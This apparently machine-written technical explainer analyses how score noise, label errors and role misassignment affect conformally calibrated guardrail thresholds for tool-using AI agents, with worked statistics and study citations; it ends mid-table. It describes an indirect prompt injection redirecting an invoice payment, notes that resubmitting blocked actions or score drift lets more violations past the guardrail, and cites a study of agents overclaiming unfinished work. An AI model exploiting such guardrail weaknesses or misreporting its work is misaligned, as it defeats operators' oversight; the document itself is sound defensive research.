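# How detector noise and labelling errors affect calibrated guardrail thresholds

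## How a guardrail threshold is calibrated and where noise enters

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, transferring money or editing a file. A guardrail checks an action the agent proposes before it takes effect. In many guardrails, a detector rates how risky the action looks, and the guardrail allows it if the rating is below a cut-off. Operators can use labelled examples to choose a cut-off meant to keep the share of harmful actions that the guardrail allows within a stated limit. Both the ratings and the labels contain errors, and either can push the true share over the limit.

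*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) starts with an agent whose user has asked it to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, and hidden text in the email redirects the payment to a new account. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the agent plants instructions in material the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) includes a similar user task and attack in a simulated bank, where the user wants to pay the bill in a text file and the attacker wants to send as much money as possible to their own account.

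The payment is a tool call, that is, an operation with named arguments, here an account and an amount. Rahman and colleagues score each argument separately, by how much more it resembles the untrusted material than the user's own request:

score = similarity(argument, untrusted text) − similarity(argument, user's prompt)

Shifting and rescaling the result then gives a score from 0 to 1. The guardrail allows an argument when its score is at most the threshold τ. When the score is higher, the guardrail puts back a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person.

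Suppose the attacker's account number scores 0.8 and the invoice amount 0.7. With τ = 0.6 the guardrail stops both, even though the user wanted the agent to read the amount from the email. With τ = 0.75 it stops only the account number, but it would also let through another attacker's account number that scored 0.7. The score measures where a value came from, but the argument's role in the call determines whether that origin is acceptable, so some guardrails give each role its own threshold.

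### Two rates that a budget can limit

An argument is a violation when untrusted input has changed its value against the user's intent, whatever its score. The violation rate is the share of all arguments that are violations and that the guardrail allows. The pass rate of violations is the share of violations that it allows. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(violation and allowed) = P(violation) × P(allowed | violation),

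so the violation rate equals the prevalence of violations times their pass rate.

The pass rate and the violation rate can differ widely. If 100 of 1,000 account numbers are violations and the guardrail allows 20 of them, the pass rate is 20% and the violation rate is 2%. With the same detector and threshold, the violation rate falls to 0.2% if attacks become rarer and only 10 in 1,000 are violations, and rises to 18% under heavy attack, when 900 in 1,000 are. Since the violation rate can never exceed the prevalence, a guardrail that blocks nothing meets a 2% budget wherever fewer than 2% of arguments are violations.

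Rahman and colleagues use a slightly different split, multiplying the prevalence of attacks by the share of attacked arguments that are both changed and allowed. The denominator of that share includes attacked arguments that the agent filled in correctly anyway, which are not violations. Their attack-conditional rate is therefore at most the pass rate of violations and can be well below it.

Published guardrails differ in which rate they cap. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a guardrail for phone agents on whole actions, such as a tap or a swipe. It counts a loss whenever the guardrail executes a harmful action, so the rate it caps is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and executed. The paper says that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of the autonomous ones, which is slightly too strong, because if the guardrail executes only half of the proposals,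 1% of all proposals can be 2% of those executed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the miss rate among violations and calibrates on violating examples alone. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates only on safe runs, so its thresholds are set to limit false alarms and put no statistical cap on missed violations.

### The calibration rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proposed the rule on which much of this work relies, conformal risk control or CRC. The operator takes n labelled examples, harmless ones included, that played no part in training the detector. For each candidate threshold τ, let k(τ) be the number of violations among them that τ would allow. The rule picks the largest τ for which

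(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the budget, here a budget on the violation rate.

With n = 499 and α = 2%, the condition becomes k(τ) + 1 ≤ 10, so the threshold may let through at most 9 violations. The operator sorts the labelled violations by score and sets τ just below the tenth lowest. The observed rate on the calibration set is then 9/499, or 1.8%, which is below 2% because of the added 1.

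The rule lets nine violations pass out of 499 examples, counting violations and non-violations together. That is 18% of the violations if there are 50, and 2% if there are 450. If there are nine or fewer, the rule blocks nothing.

The added 1 stands for the next example, whose label is not yet known. Angelopoulos and colleagues imagine adding this example to the calibration set and choosing the largest threshold whose average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. Nobody can compute that threshold without the missing label, but the rule's own threshold is never looser, because the rule already counts the new example as an allowed violation. If all n + 1 examples are interchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the imagined threshold is the average, which is at most α. A stricter threshold cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss at the rule's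 threshold is also at most α. This last step requires the loss to move in one direction as τ rises, which it does here because a looser threshold never blocks something that a tighter one allowed.

They also show that the rule leaves little of the budget unused. If the examples are independent, the scores are continuous, and there are enough violations for the budget to constrain the threshold, the expected rate is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 1.6% in the example.

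The smallest budget α that the rule can certify is 1/(n + 1), the inflated rate of a threshold with no calibration violations (k(τ) = 0). This minimum is 0.2% for 499 examples and 16.7% for five. A 2% budget requires at least 49 examples, and a 1% budget at least 99. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the condition as α − (1 − α)/n > 0, which rearranges to α > 1/(n + 1), the same minimum but with a strict inequality.

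The minimum number of calibration examples matters for rare kinds of argument. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 examples per model for arguments that name a destination, enough for a 1% budget, but only 0 to 22 per split for arguments that carry a credential. Below the minimum, no useful threshold qualifies and the rule blocks everything. Ray points out that the resulting certificate is still valid but vacuous.

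### What the guarantee covers

CRC assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the next deployed example could swap places without changing their joint distribution. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states that this holds if all the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and the score was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration points. The detector's training data may differ in kind from the deployment data, as long as it excludes the calibration examples and the detector stays fixed after training. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) formalises this by assuming exchangeability conditional on the training data. Tuning the detector on the calibration set breaks the assumption, as does a new agent model or a new style of attack.

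When the budget limits the violation rate, a change in how often attacks occur also breaks the guarantee. Calibrating on violations alone avoids this problem because it only requires the calibration violations to be exchangeable with later ones. With 499 labelled violations and a 2% budget on their pass rate, the same arithmetic gives a limit of nine that may pass. However, all 499 examples must now be violations, which are harder to collect than ordinary traffic.

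Calibration also depends on what counts as one example. Two recipients in one email are hardly independent. Rahman and colleagues count every argument separately and acknowledge that n can then overstate the amount of evidence. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the same rule to whole agent runs, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, and only the runs need to be exchangeable.

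Even when the assumption holds, CRC's 2% limit applies to an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples, so the threshold chosen from an operator's single calibration set can have a true violation rate above 2%. In the example with n = 499, if the examples are independent, the scores have no ties and violations are common enough, that rate follows a Beta(10, 490) distribution. The rate has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and it exceeds 2% for roughly 46% of calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues report a similar spread in a test on medical images with a 10% budget and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the error rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

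An operator who wants assurance about the one threshold in use needs a high-probability guarantee, which usually comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) defines this bound as the smallest error rate at which k or fewer errors in n independent trials would have a probability below δ, where k is the number of errors observed. The bound is at or above the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends exact binomial calculations of this kind whenever the loss is binary. The operator then picks the largest τ whose bound stays within the budget.

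This is much stricter. With n = 499 and δ = 5%, allowing nine violations gives a bound of about 3.1%, and bringing the bound under 2% means allowing at most four. The minimum sample also grows, to 149 examples for a 2% budget and 299 for a 1% budget, and at those sizes no violations are allowed. The bound also requires independent examples, whereas CRC requires only exchangeable ones.

The difference affects how to read experiments that report compliance, the share of random splits or test conditions in which the measured violation rate stays within budget. A CRC threshold that uses its full budget would comply in only a little over half of the splits. Compliance near 100% means the threshold is keeping the violation rate well below budget, whatever the reason.

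### Three errors that "detector noise" can mean

Writers use the phrase loosely, and the errors it can refer to enter the calculation at different points.

Score noise is error in the detector's score. For example, the attacker's account number should score 0.8 but might score 0.55 because of wording elsewhere in the email that has no bearing on the payment. Score noise always affects deployment, since the guardrail uses a score for every proposed action. If the calibration scores come from the same noisy detector, the noise affects calibration too, and the count k(τ) already reflects it. Noise that appears or grows after the operator freezes the threshold is the main concern, because it can raise the violation rate without showing up in the calibration data.

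A violation label can be wrong in two ways. The calibration set might mark the invoice case as harmless because the annotator missed the changed account number (a missed violation), or mark an ordinary payment as an attack (a false violation). Opoku and Banahene distinguish the raw score, which is available while the agent is running, from the audited label, which is used afterwards for calibration, evaluation and reporting. Labels can come from human audit, reference answers, deterministic checks or another model acting as verifier, and each source makes its own mistakes. Label noise affects the guardrail only through calibration, where it makes the count k(τ) wrong, because the running guardrail never uses labels. But if the test data contain the same errors, the measured violation rate will also be wrong, and an operator could miss a badly placed threshold.

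The remaining error is assigning an argument the wrong role. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts arguments into six roles: target (a recipient, address or other destination), command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) and control (a setting that changes behaviour). Its automatic procedure picked the right role 87.1% of the time on 20 real tools. Some cases are hard to settle, because an argument named "query" may be plain content in one tool and something close to a command in another. If each role has its own threshold, a role error puts an example in the wrong role's calibration data, and at deployment it sends an argument to the wrong threshold. If all roles share one threshold, role errors don't affect what passes, but they still distort any violation rates reported by role.

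### How Rahman and colleagues set up their experiments

In their July 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues include two of these errors, score noise and role-label noise, in their stress tests. In one test, they raise the score's noise level σ from 0 to 0.40 over nine stages, where the score runs from 0 to 1. In another, they corrupt a share of the role labels. The violation labels follow from the attacks themselves, because an argument is a violation if it carries out the injected goal.

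The material comes from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking), which Debenedetti and colleagues pair with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. Program code checks the outcomes instead of a judging model, which an injected instruction could mislead into a false verdict. *InjecAgent* (2024) is simpler. Debenedetti and colleagues say it gives the model a single piece of adversarial data as a tool's output, without a longer task to plan.

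Six models produced the agent runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper calls them "frontier models", but they date from 2024 and 2025 and were no longer at the frontier when it appeared. Rahman and colleagues recorded the runs under live attack, then replayed them without calling the models again, randomly splitting the recorded arguments into calibration and test sets, typically 20 times. Replay makes every number reproducible but leaves out what an agent does after a block, such as trying another route to the same end. Ray shows that, in principle, once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, scores from unguarded runs may not be enough to determine how the guarded system trades safety against usefulness. The study's usefulness figures are therefore estimates based on recorded runs.

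The main detector is the similarity score from the invoice example, and it is weak. Its area under the ROC curve for destination arguments is 0.71, so a randomly chosen violation outscores a randomly chosen harmless argument 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A second score reaches 0.93, but it uses the attacker's own text, which is also the source of the violation labels. Rahman and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on detector quality and not as something to deploy. Some of the paper's comparisons use the first score and others use the second, so their results are not interchangeable.

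The budget limits the violation rate for destinations and credentials to 1% when calibration and test data come from the same source and to 2% when conditions change between them. In the AgentDojo data, attacks reach 85% to 94% of destination arguments, far more than they would in any ordinary deployment, so the violation rate and the attack-conditional rate are almost equal there. The certificates cover only the values of arguments. They do not cover an agent picking the wrong tool, leaving out a step or performing steps in a harmful order. The study also does not test attackers who use a model's gradients to optimise their text.

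The noise experiments repeatedly use a fixed single threshold as a baseline, which Rahman and colleagues call "PACT-inspired". PACT itself, a system by Fan and colleagues, records where each value came from, ranks the sources by trust and checks each argument against a requirement for its role, so text from a webpage may fill the body of an email but never the recipient. It has no risk score or calibrated cut-off. The imitation also checks individual arguments, but it uses the similarity score and drops the role-specific requirements, which Fan and colleagues found to be essential in their own tests. Rahman and colleagues state that their stand-ins are not full reproductions. They also use the name for more than one variant. The version in the main comparison works argument by argument, while an ablation uses a single threshold frozen on the source data. Figures for this baseline are evidence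 about a fixed threshold on a weak score and should not count for or against PACT.

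## What score noise does to a fixed threshold

Suppose an operator freezes a threshold and the detector's scores later become noisier. An action that used to score s now scores s + ε, where ε is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to s or to whether the action is a violation. At the strict thresholds most operators want, the upward and downward errors don't cancel out, and more violations get through.

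An example with normal distributions shows how much noise can matter at a fixed threshold. Scores have mean 3 for violations and mean 0 for harmless actions, both with standard deviation 1. The operator wants at most 2% of violations to pass. Since 2% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.054 standard deviations below its mean, the threshold is τ = 3 − 2.054 = 0.946, which allows 83% of harmless actions. The operator knows both distributions exactly, so the example has no calibration error.

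Now add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the violating scores keep their mean of 3 but have variance 1 + σ². The threshold stays where it was, and

pass rate of violations = Φ((0.946 − 3) / √(1 + σ²)) = Φ(−2.054 / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The pass rate rises from 2% to about 3.3% at σ = 0.5 and 7.3% at σ = 1. For harmless actions the same step gives Φ(0.946 / √(1 + σ²)), so the share allowed falls from 83% to 75% at σ = 1. The guardrail gets worse at both of its jobs.

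Setting a budget on the violation rate doesn't avoid the problem, because the violation rate is the pass rate times the prevalence. If 10% of actions are violations, noise with σ = 1 raises the violation rate from 0.2% to 0.73%.

### Why strict thresholds suffer

Without noise, 20 of 1,000 violations score below the threshold and pass. At σ = 1, noise moves about 7 of these above the threshold, where the guardrail stops them, and about 60 of the other 980 below it, so 73 pass. More violations move down than up because a strict threshold is in the lower tail of the violating scores, with few violations below it and many just above.

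The same reasoning works without normal distributions. Let F(x) be the share of violations whose noise-free score is at most x, and let f be the density of those scores. The guardrail allows a violation when s + ε ≤ τ, which is the same as s ≤ τ − ε, so the new pass rate is the average of F(τ − ε) over the noise. For small noise and a smooth density, expanding F around τ gives a first-order term that averages to zero and a second-order term that does not:

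change in pass rate ≈ (σ² / 2) × f′(τ).

The slope f′(τ) is positive wherever violating scores become more common as the score rises, which is true throughout the lower tail. In the example, the slope is 0.099, which gives pass rates of 3.2% at σ = 0.5 and 7.0% at σ = 1, close to the exact figures.

The change in the pass rate grows with the square of σ, so a little noise has almost no effect. At σ = 0.1 the pass rate is 2.05%. This holds only if the density of violating scores is smooth. If those scores begin abruptly at the threshold, normally distributed noise raises the pass rate by about 0.4σ times the density just above the threshold, so the increase is proportional to σ even when σ is small.

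The table gives the pass rate for thresholds of different strictness, with the same violating scores.

| Pass rate without noise | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.29% | 1.4% |

Noise raises the pass rate by the most percentage points at the loosest threshold, but the strictest threshold exceeds its budget by the largest factor. At σ = 1, the pass rate is 1.8 times its intended value for the 10% threshold and 14 times for the 0.1% threshold. An operator who chose 0.1% because a single leaked credential would be disastrous therefore gets the largest relative overrun.

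### When noise lowers the pass rate

If the threshold is above the mean of the violating scores, noise lowers the violation rate instead of raising it, because the density slopes downwards there. The threshold can be this high when violations are rare and the budget limits the violation rate. For example, if 2.5% of actions are violations and the budget is 2%, the guardrail can let 80% of violations pass without exceeding the budget, which puts the threshold at 3.84. Noise with σ = 1 then lowers the pass rate to 72% and the violation rate from 2% to 1.8%. It also raises the share of harmless actions that the guardrail blocks, from under 0.01% to about 0.3%.

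In this example, noise raises pass rates that start below 50% and lowers those that start above it, because the normal distribution is symmetric. With a 2% budget, a 50% pass rate for violations corresponds to a prevalence of 4%. As noise grows, the pass rates for violations and harmless actions both approach 50%, and the guardrail's decisions become close to random. A guardrail that already let most violations through therefore looks safer under noise, because it lets fewer of them through.

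### Bias and rescaling are different problems

Scores can also drift without becoming more random. If an update lowers every score by b, the pass rate in the example becomes Φ(−2.054 + b). With b = 0.5 it is 6.0%, compared with 3.3% for noise of the same size. With b = 0.1 it is 2.5%, compared with 2.05%. Even a small bias matters because its effect is roughly proportional to its size. Raising every score by 0.5 instead cuts the pass rate to 0.5%, but it also reduces the share of harmless actions allowed from 83% to 67%.

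Rescaling multiplies every score by a constant. Multiplying by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.946 to 1.18, and 3.5% of violations pass. Multiplying by 1.25 has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and the pass rate for violations falls to 1.2%.

Neither the bias nor the scaling factor changes the order of the scores, so an operator who knows its value can adjust the threshold and recover exactly the old decisions. Noise does change the order. At σ = 1, it lowers the chance that a random violation outscores a random harmless action from 98% to 93%, and moving the threshold cannot reverse this. Recalibration can bring the pass rate back to 2%, but only by blocking more harmless actions.

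Averaging several runs of the detector reduces noise but not bias. The mean of k independent runs has noise variance σ²/k, so averaging four runs reduces σ from 1 to 0.5 and the pass rate from 7.3% to 3.3%. (Independent runs also help an attacker who can resubmit an action until it gets a low score.) *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in essay grading by language models. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat gradings came from the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each judge's overall severity hardly depended on temperature, with mean shifts of at most 9 points in 1,000. Averaging a judge's runs therefore makes its grades more consistent but doesn't correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient.

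Changing a judge's instructions can shift its ratings by much more. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its prompt, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure accounted for most of that variation. If an operator edits a detector's prompt after freezing the threshold, the effect on its scores will probably be closer to a bias than to zero-mean noise.

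### The noise ramp on recorded agent runs

Rahman and colleagues ran their nine-stage noise test on four models with 20 random seeds and a 2% budget for destination arguments. As σ went from 0 to 0.40, the violation rate of their fixed single threshold, the "PACT-inspired" baseline, rose at every stage, from 1.7% to 5.7%. It was within budget at only one stage, which must be the first, before they added noise. In a separate test over a range of noise levels, the same baseline's compliance was between 45% and 63%. In the nine-stage test, recalibrated thresholds and thresholds set separately for each role stayed within budget.

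The direction agrees with the derivation, but the paper gives only σ for the noise. It does not state the distribution, whether each argument received its own independent draw, or whether the noise was added before or after the scores were rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. The order could matter, because if the noise came first and the rescaling then fitted the wider raw scores into the same range, the experiment would mix noise with a change of scale. Clipping, which the paper doesn't mention either, would not change any decision, because a score raised to 0 is still below the threshold and one lowered to 1 is still above it.

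We also cannot use the size of the rise to check the normal formula, because the effect of noise depends on σ relative to the spread of the violating scores. That spread was 1 in the example, but the paper does not report it for the ramp. A σ of 0.40 would be moderate if the standard deviation of those scores were 0.4 and very large if it were 0.1.

If the nine stages are evenly spaced, the rate rose from 1.7% to above 2% in the first step, from σ = 0 to 0.05. That is at least 0.3 points of the total 4.0-point rise. If the rise were proportional to σ², the first of the eight steps would add only 1/64 of the total, or 0.06 points. Two things could explain the faster start: violations bunched just above the threshold, or noise that soon becomes large compared with the spread of the scores.

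The baseline also began close to its limit, with 0.3 points to spare. An operator who expects noise can leave more room in advance. In the running example, keeping the pass rate at 2% when σ reaches 0.5 requires a threshold of 0.704, which lets 1.1% of violations pass when there is no noise. Keeping it at 2% when σ reaches 1 requires a threshold of 0.095. Without noise, that threshold lets about 0.2% of violations pass, but it allows only 54% of harmless actions instead of 83%.

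### A bound that holds for any change in the scores

These calculations need a model of the noise. A cruder guarantee needs only a measure of how far the scores have moved. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The argument is a violation and its score is at most τ" is one such event. If its probability was at most α under calibration conditions, then

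violation rate in deployment ≤ α + TV,

where TV is the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of scores together with their labels. Rahman and colleagues state this bound for each role separately. It covers bias, rescaling and changes in the prevalence of violations as well as noise.

The bound can be loose because the event whose probability changes most may have little to do with the guardrail. For violations in the running example at σ = 1, that event is a score more than 1.18 from the mean in either direction. Noise raises its probability from about 24% to 41%, so the distance is about 0.17 and the bound on the pass rate is about 19%, while the true pass rate is 7.3%. Half of the distance comes from violations with unusually high scores, which the guardrail blocks anyway. Comparing only events of the form "the score is at most x" reduces the largest difference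 to 8.3 points and the bound to about 10%.

The bound is even looser in mixed traffic. Suppose 10% of actions are violations and the violation rate before noise is 0.2%. The scores of harmless actions spread out too, which keeps the overall distance at 0.17 and gives a bound of about 17% on the violation rate. This bound is useless because only 10% of actions are violations. Counting only the change among violations adds 10% of 0.17, or 1.7 points, to the original 0.2%, which gives a bound of 1.9%, compared with a true rate of 0.73%. But an operator with enough labelled violations from the new conditions to estimate that change could just count how many of them pass.

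The bound can be very loose for detectors that give whole-number ratings. If a judge rates actions from 1 to 10 and the threshold is 6.5, adding continuous noise of at most 0.1 changes no decision. But the noisy scores are almost never whole numbers, so the total variation distance between the original and noisy score distributions is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%.

In Rahman and colleagues' noise experiments, the measured distance was a poor guide to the violation rate. For the frozen single threshold, the correlation between the two was 0.19, so a linear relationship accounts for about 4% of the variation. Their fixed per-role threshold reached a 2% violation rate only at a distance of about 0.41, where the bound would permit more than 40%. An upper bound does not imply that violations grow with distance. For example, a bias that raises every score increases the distance but lowers the violation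 rate. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless say the bound predicts this growth, and they suggest estimating the distance to decide when to recalibrate.

Another approach limits how far the noise can move a single score. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, study calibration data in which the noise comes from imprecise labels. They assume that the noise changes a score by less than some margin with probability at least 1 − δ. Calibrating to a slightly stricter error rate and moving the threshold by the margin then restores the guarantee. The same idea carries over to a guardrail with noisy scores in deployment. For any margin m, a violation can pass only if its noise-free score was at most τ + m or the noise lowered it by at least m, so

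pass rate ≤ F(τ + m) + P(noise lowers the score by m or more).

This bound holds even if the noise is not normal and depends on the action, but using it to set the threshold can block many more harmless actions than necessary. In the example at σ = 0.5, an operator could give half of the 2% budget to each term. The noise lowers a score by more than 1.16 only 1% of the time, and 1% of violations have noise-free scores below 0.67, so the threshold has to be 0.67 − 1.16 = −0.49. The guardrail then allows 33% of harmless actions and about 0.1% of violations. An operator who fully knew the distributions could have set the threshold at 0.704, which would have met the 2% budget exactly and allowed 74% of harmless actions. Javanmardi and colleagues say that choosing the margin and δ in practice is still an open problem.

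### How much scores vary from run to run

A detector built on a language model can give different results for identical input. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation caused by sampling, but not the variation caused by rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and serving software changes that order depending on how many requests it processes together.

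Rounding can have anywhere from a negligible to a severe effect on a text classifier's scores. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and rescored the same texts under different serving conditions. Under identical conditions, the scores repeated exactly. In full 32-bit arithmetic, changing the number of texts per batch moved probabilities by less than 0.00001 and changed no label in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, the largest shift from the same change was 56.7 percentage points, and 8-bit arithmetic produced larger shifts. With one kind of 8-bit arithmetic, a text's score also depended on which other texts were in its batch, because the software computed a common scale from all of them. In batches of 256, this changed about 3.7% of labels for the most sensitive type of classifier.

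Rounding changed labels only where the two leading classes were almost tied. A guardrail with a strict threshold decides elsewhere on the scale, so stable labels are little evidence that its decisions are stable. Kasa and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring probabilities. Their classifiers were small and sorted film reviews, news and emotions, so the figures do not carry over directly to guard models, but large models have the same underlying problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that token probabilities varied much more in bf16 than in the two more precise formats, even with sampling switched off.

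Most measurements on safety judges record verdicts instead of scores. *AURA-Eval* (2026) ran three judges on 84 agent actions, three times each at temperature zero. All three runs gave the same verdict, safe or unsafe, on 98.8% of the actions for Claude Opus 4.6, 97.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94.0% for GPT-5.4. The same judges agreed with the human reference labels on only 73% to 77% of the actions, so most of their errors would recur in a rerun. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether agents had been honest about leaving work unfinished, repeating the judgement eight times on identical input for each of 774 agent runs. The verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the runs, and an individual verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time.

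Older judges were sometimes inconsistent between runs too. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges chose the safer of two responses, and only one model kept all its preferences when rerun at temperature zero. The paper attributes part of the inconsistency to batching and notes that a vote can flip only when the judge rates the two responses almost equally.

Noise can change the pass rate even when agreement between verdicts is high. In the running example at σ = 0.5, noise changes the guardrail's decision on only 2.4% of violations, yet the pass rate rises by two thirds, from 2% to 3.3%. Agreement rates of 94% to 99% cannot rule out an effect of that size.

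In studies that report numerical ratings, how much the ratings change between runs depends on the task. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which scores how safely models handle conversations with images, three reruns of the judge barely changed most models' scores, though averages over many conversations can hide noise in individual ones. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between three runs of general-purpose judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a benchmark of open-ended chat, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, far below the customary standard of 0.8.

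The noise can also be concentrated in a few cases. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), the standard deviation of an automated scorer's ratings of the same patient's review averaged 0.041 across patients. The median was zero, so the rating never changed for at least half of the patients. Rare, large errors can do more harm than their average size suggests. If noise had no effect on 96% of violations but gave the remaining 4% a 50% chance of passing, the pass rate in the running example would nearly double, from 2% to 3.9%.

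None of these studies reports the run-to-run standard deviation of an agent guardrail's score, which is the σ in the formula. The closest figures come from changes in prompt wording. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) scored the same inputs with differently worded prompts and found that the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, well inside the range of Rahman and colleagues' ramp. If the operator settles on one wording before calibrating, the calibration scores already include that wording's effect on each input. Switching later to a wording with different effects of the same size and no overall bias would let different violations through at about the same rate. A strict threshold's pass rate rises only if the change adds spread to the scores.

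The operator has no such control over the wording of user messages, websites and emails. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased the inputs to six guard models from the LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families without changing their meaning. The label changed for fewer than 1% of the inputs that a model had confidently rated safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe.

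## What recalibration restores and what it costs

An operator who suspects a detector has become noisier can choose a new threshold using scores that already contain the noise. Conformal risk control (CRC) then gives the same guarantee as before, but the new threshold is usually stricter, so the guardrail blocks more harmless actions.

### Why a noisy score still gives a valid threshold

Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof of the CRC guarantee requires exchangeable examples and a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold rises. The proof holds regardless of how well the score separates violations from harmless actions.

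Suppose the detector adds an error ε to each score. With the errors fixed, raising the threshold can still only let more actions through. If the errors arise in the same way for every example, swapping two examples together with their errors leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The losses therefore remain exchangeable, and the expected violation rate is still at most α. The errors don't have to average to zero, and they may be larger for violations than for harmless actions, as long as the same was true during calibration.

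*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) relies on this argument to add noise on purpose. The paper is mainly about conformal prediction, where a classifier returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method adds one random draw of noise to each calibration image and each new image, then calibrates with the noisy scores. The guarantee holds because every image gets the same treatment, and the paper shows that it also holds for CRC.

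The added noise limits what an attacker can achieve by altering only the new image, which does break exchangeability. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, an alteration of size r can raise an error rate of α to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r/σ). With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, calibrating to about 10% therefore keeps the rate under 15%. In a test on street scenes with these settings, allowing for alterations enlarged the area marked as possibly containing a car from an average of 8.3% of the image to 11.0%. The bound applies to the error rate averaged over the noise, so an attacker who knows the random draws in advance can defeat it.

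Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves a similar result for high-probability guarantees, which hold for any fixed function of the available scores designed without the calibration data. He tested six confidence scores on language-model outputs, and some ranked errors hardly better than chance. Across five random splits and all three of his statistical bounds, only 3 of 1,031 certified thresholds exceeded their risk limit on test data. Most combinations of model, dataset and score received no certificate, largely because the models' error rates were far above the limit.

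### Conditions that can fail

The live detector must be as noisy as the one that scored the calibration set. In the earlier example, scores before noise have mean 3 for violations and 0 for harmless actions, with standard deviation 1, and at most 2% of violations may pass. An operator might average four runs per calibration example, which reduces the noise σ from 1 to 0.5 and gives a threshold of 0.704. If the live guardrail runs the detector only once, 5.2% of violations pass.

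Retries cause a similar mismatch. Calibrating on single runs at σ = 1 gives the correct threshold, 0.095. But if the agent can resubmit each blocked action once, and the new score has a fresh error, 3.7% of violations get through.

Errors that all the calibration scores share are harder to notice. If a server setting raises every score by 0.5 on the day of calibration, the threshold is 0.5 too high. With no other noise, 6.0% of violations pass once the setting changes back. Spreading the examples over many days would help, but collecting more on the same day would not.

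The fresh labels must also be correct, because wrong ones change the count of violations from which the rule sets the threshold.

Noise does not increase the minimum number of calibration examples. If the examples are independent and no scores tie, how much the true pass rate varies between calibration sets depends only on how many violations each set contains and how many of them may pass. A small fresh set is still more likely to yield a threshold that lets too many violations pass. The true pass rate exceeds 4% for fewer than 1% of calibration sets with 499 violations, but for about 14% of sets with 49, the fewest that a 2% budget permits. If an operator draws five sets of 499 violations each and keeps the loosest threshold, the average pass rate rises from 2% to about 2.8%.

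Dependence between examples matters when one agent run supplies several arguments of the same role. Rahman and colleagues describe two remedies: keeping one randomly chosen argument per role from each run, or counting a run as a single loss if any of its arguments is an allowed violation. Their main experiments use neither remedy. Each run contains at most one violation per role, so the dependence affects only the harmless arguments in the total.

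### What the stricter threshold blocks

In the running example, the threshold that keeps the pass rate at 2% is

τ = 3 − 2.054 × √(1 + σ²),

and the share of harmless actions allowed is then

Φ(3 / √(1 + σ²) − 2.054).

At σ = 1, the threshold falls from 0.946 to 0.095, and the share of harmless actions allowed falls from 83% to 53%. With the old threshold, the noisy guardrail would have allowed 75% of them, so the noise accounts for about 8 percentage points of the loss and the stricter threshold for about 22. As σ grows without limit, the shares of harmless actions and violations allowed both approach 2%. In that limit, the guardrail still meets its budget but blocks 98% of all actions.

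The next table gives the share of harmless actions allowed after recalibration for several budgets on the pass rate.

| Budget on the pass rate | Without noise | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1 |
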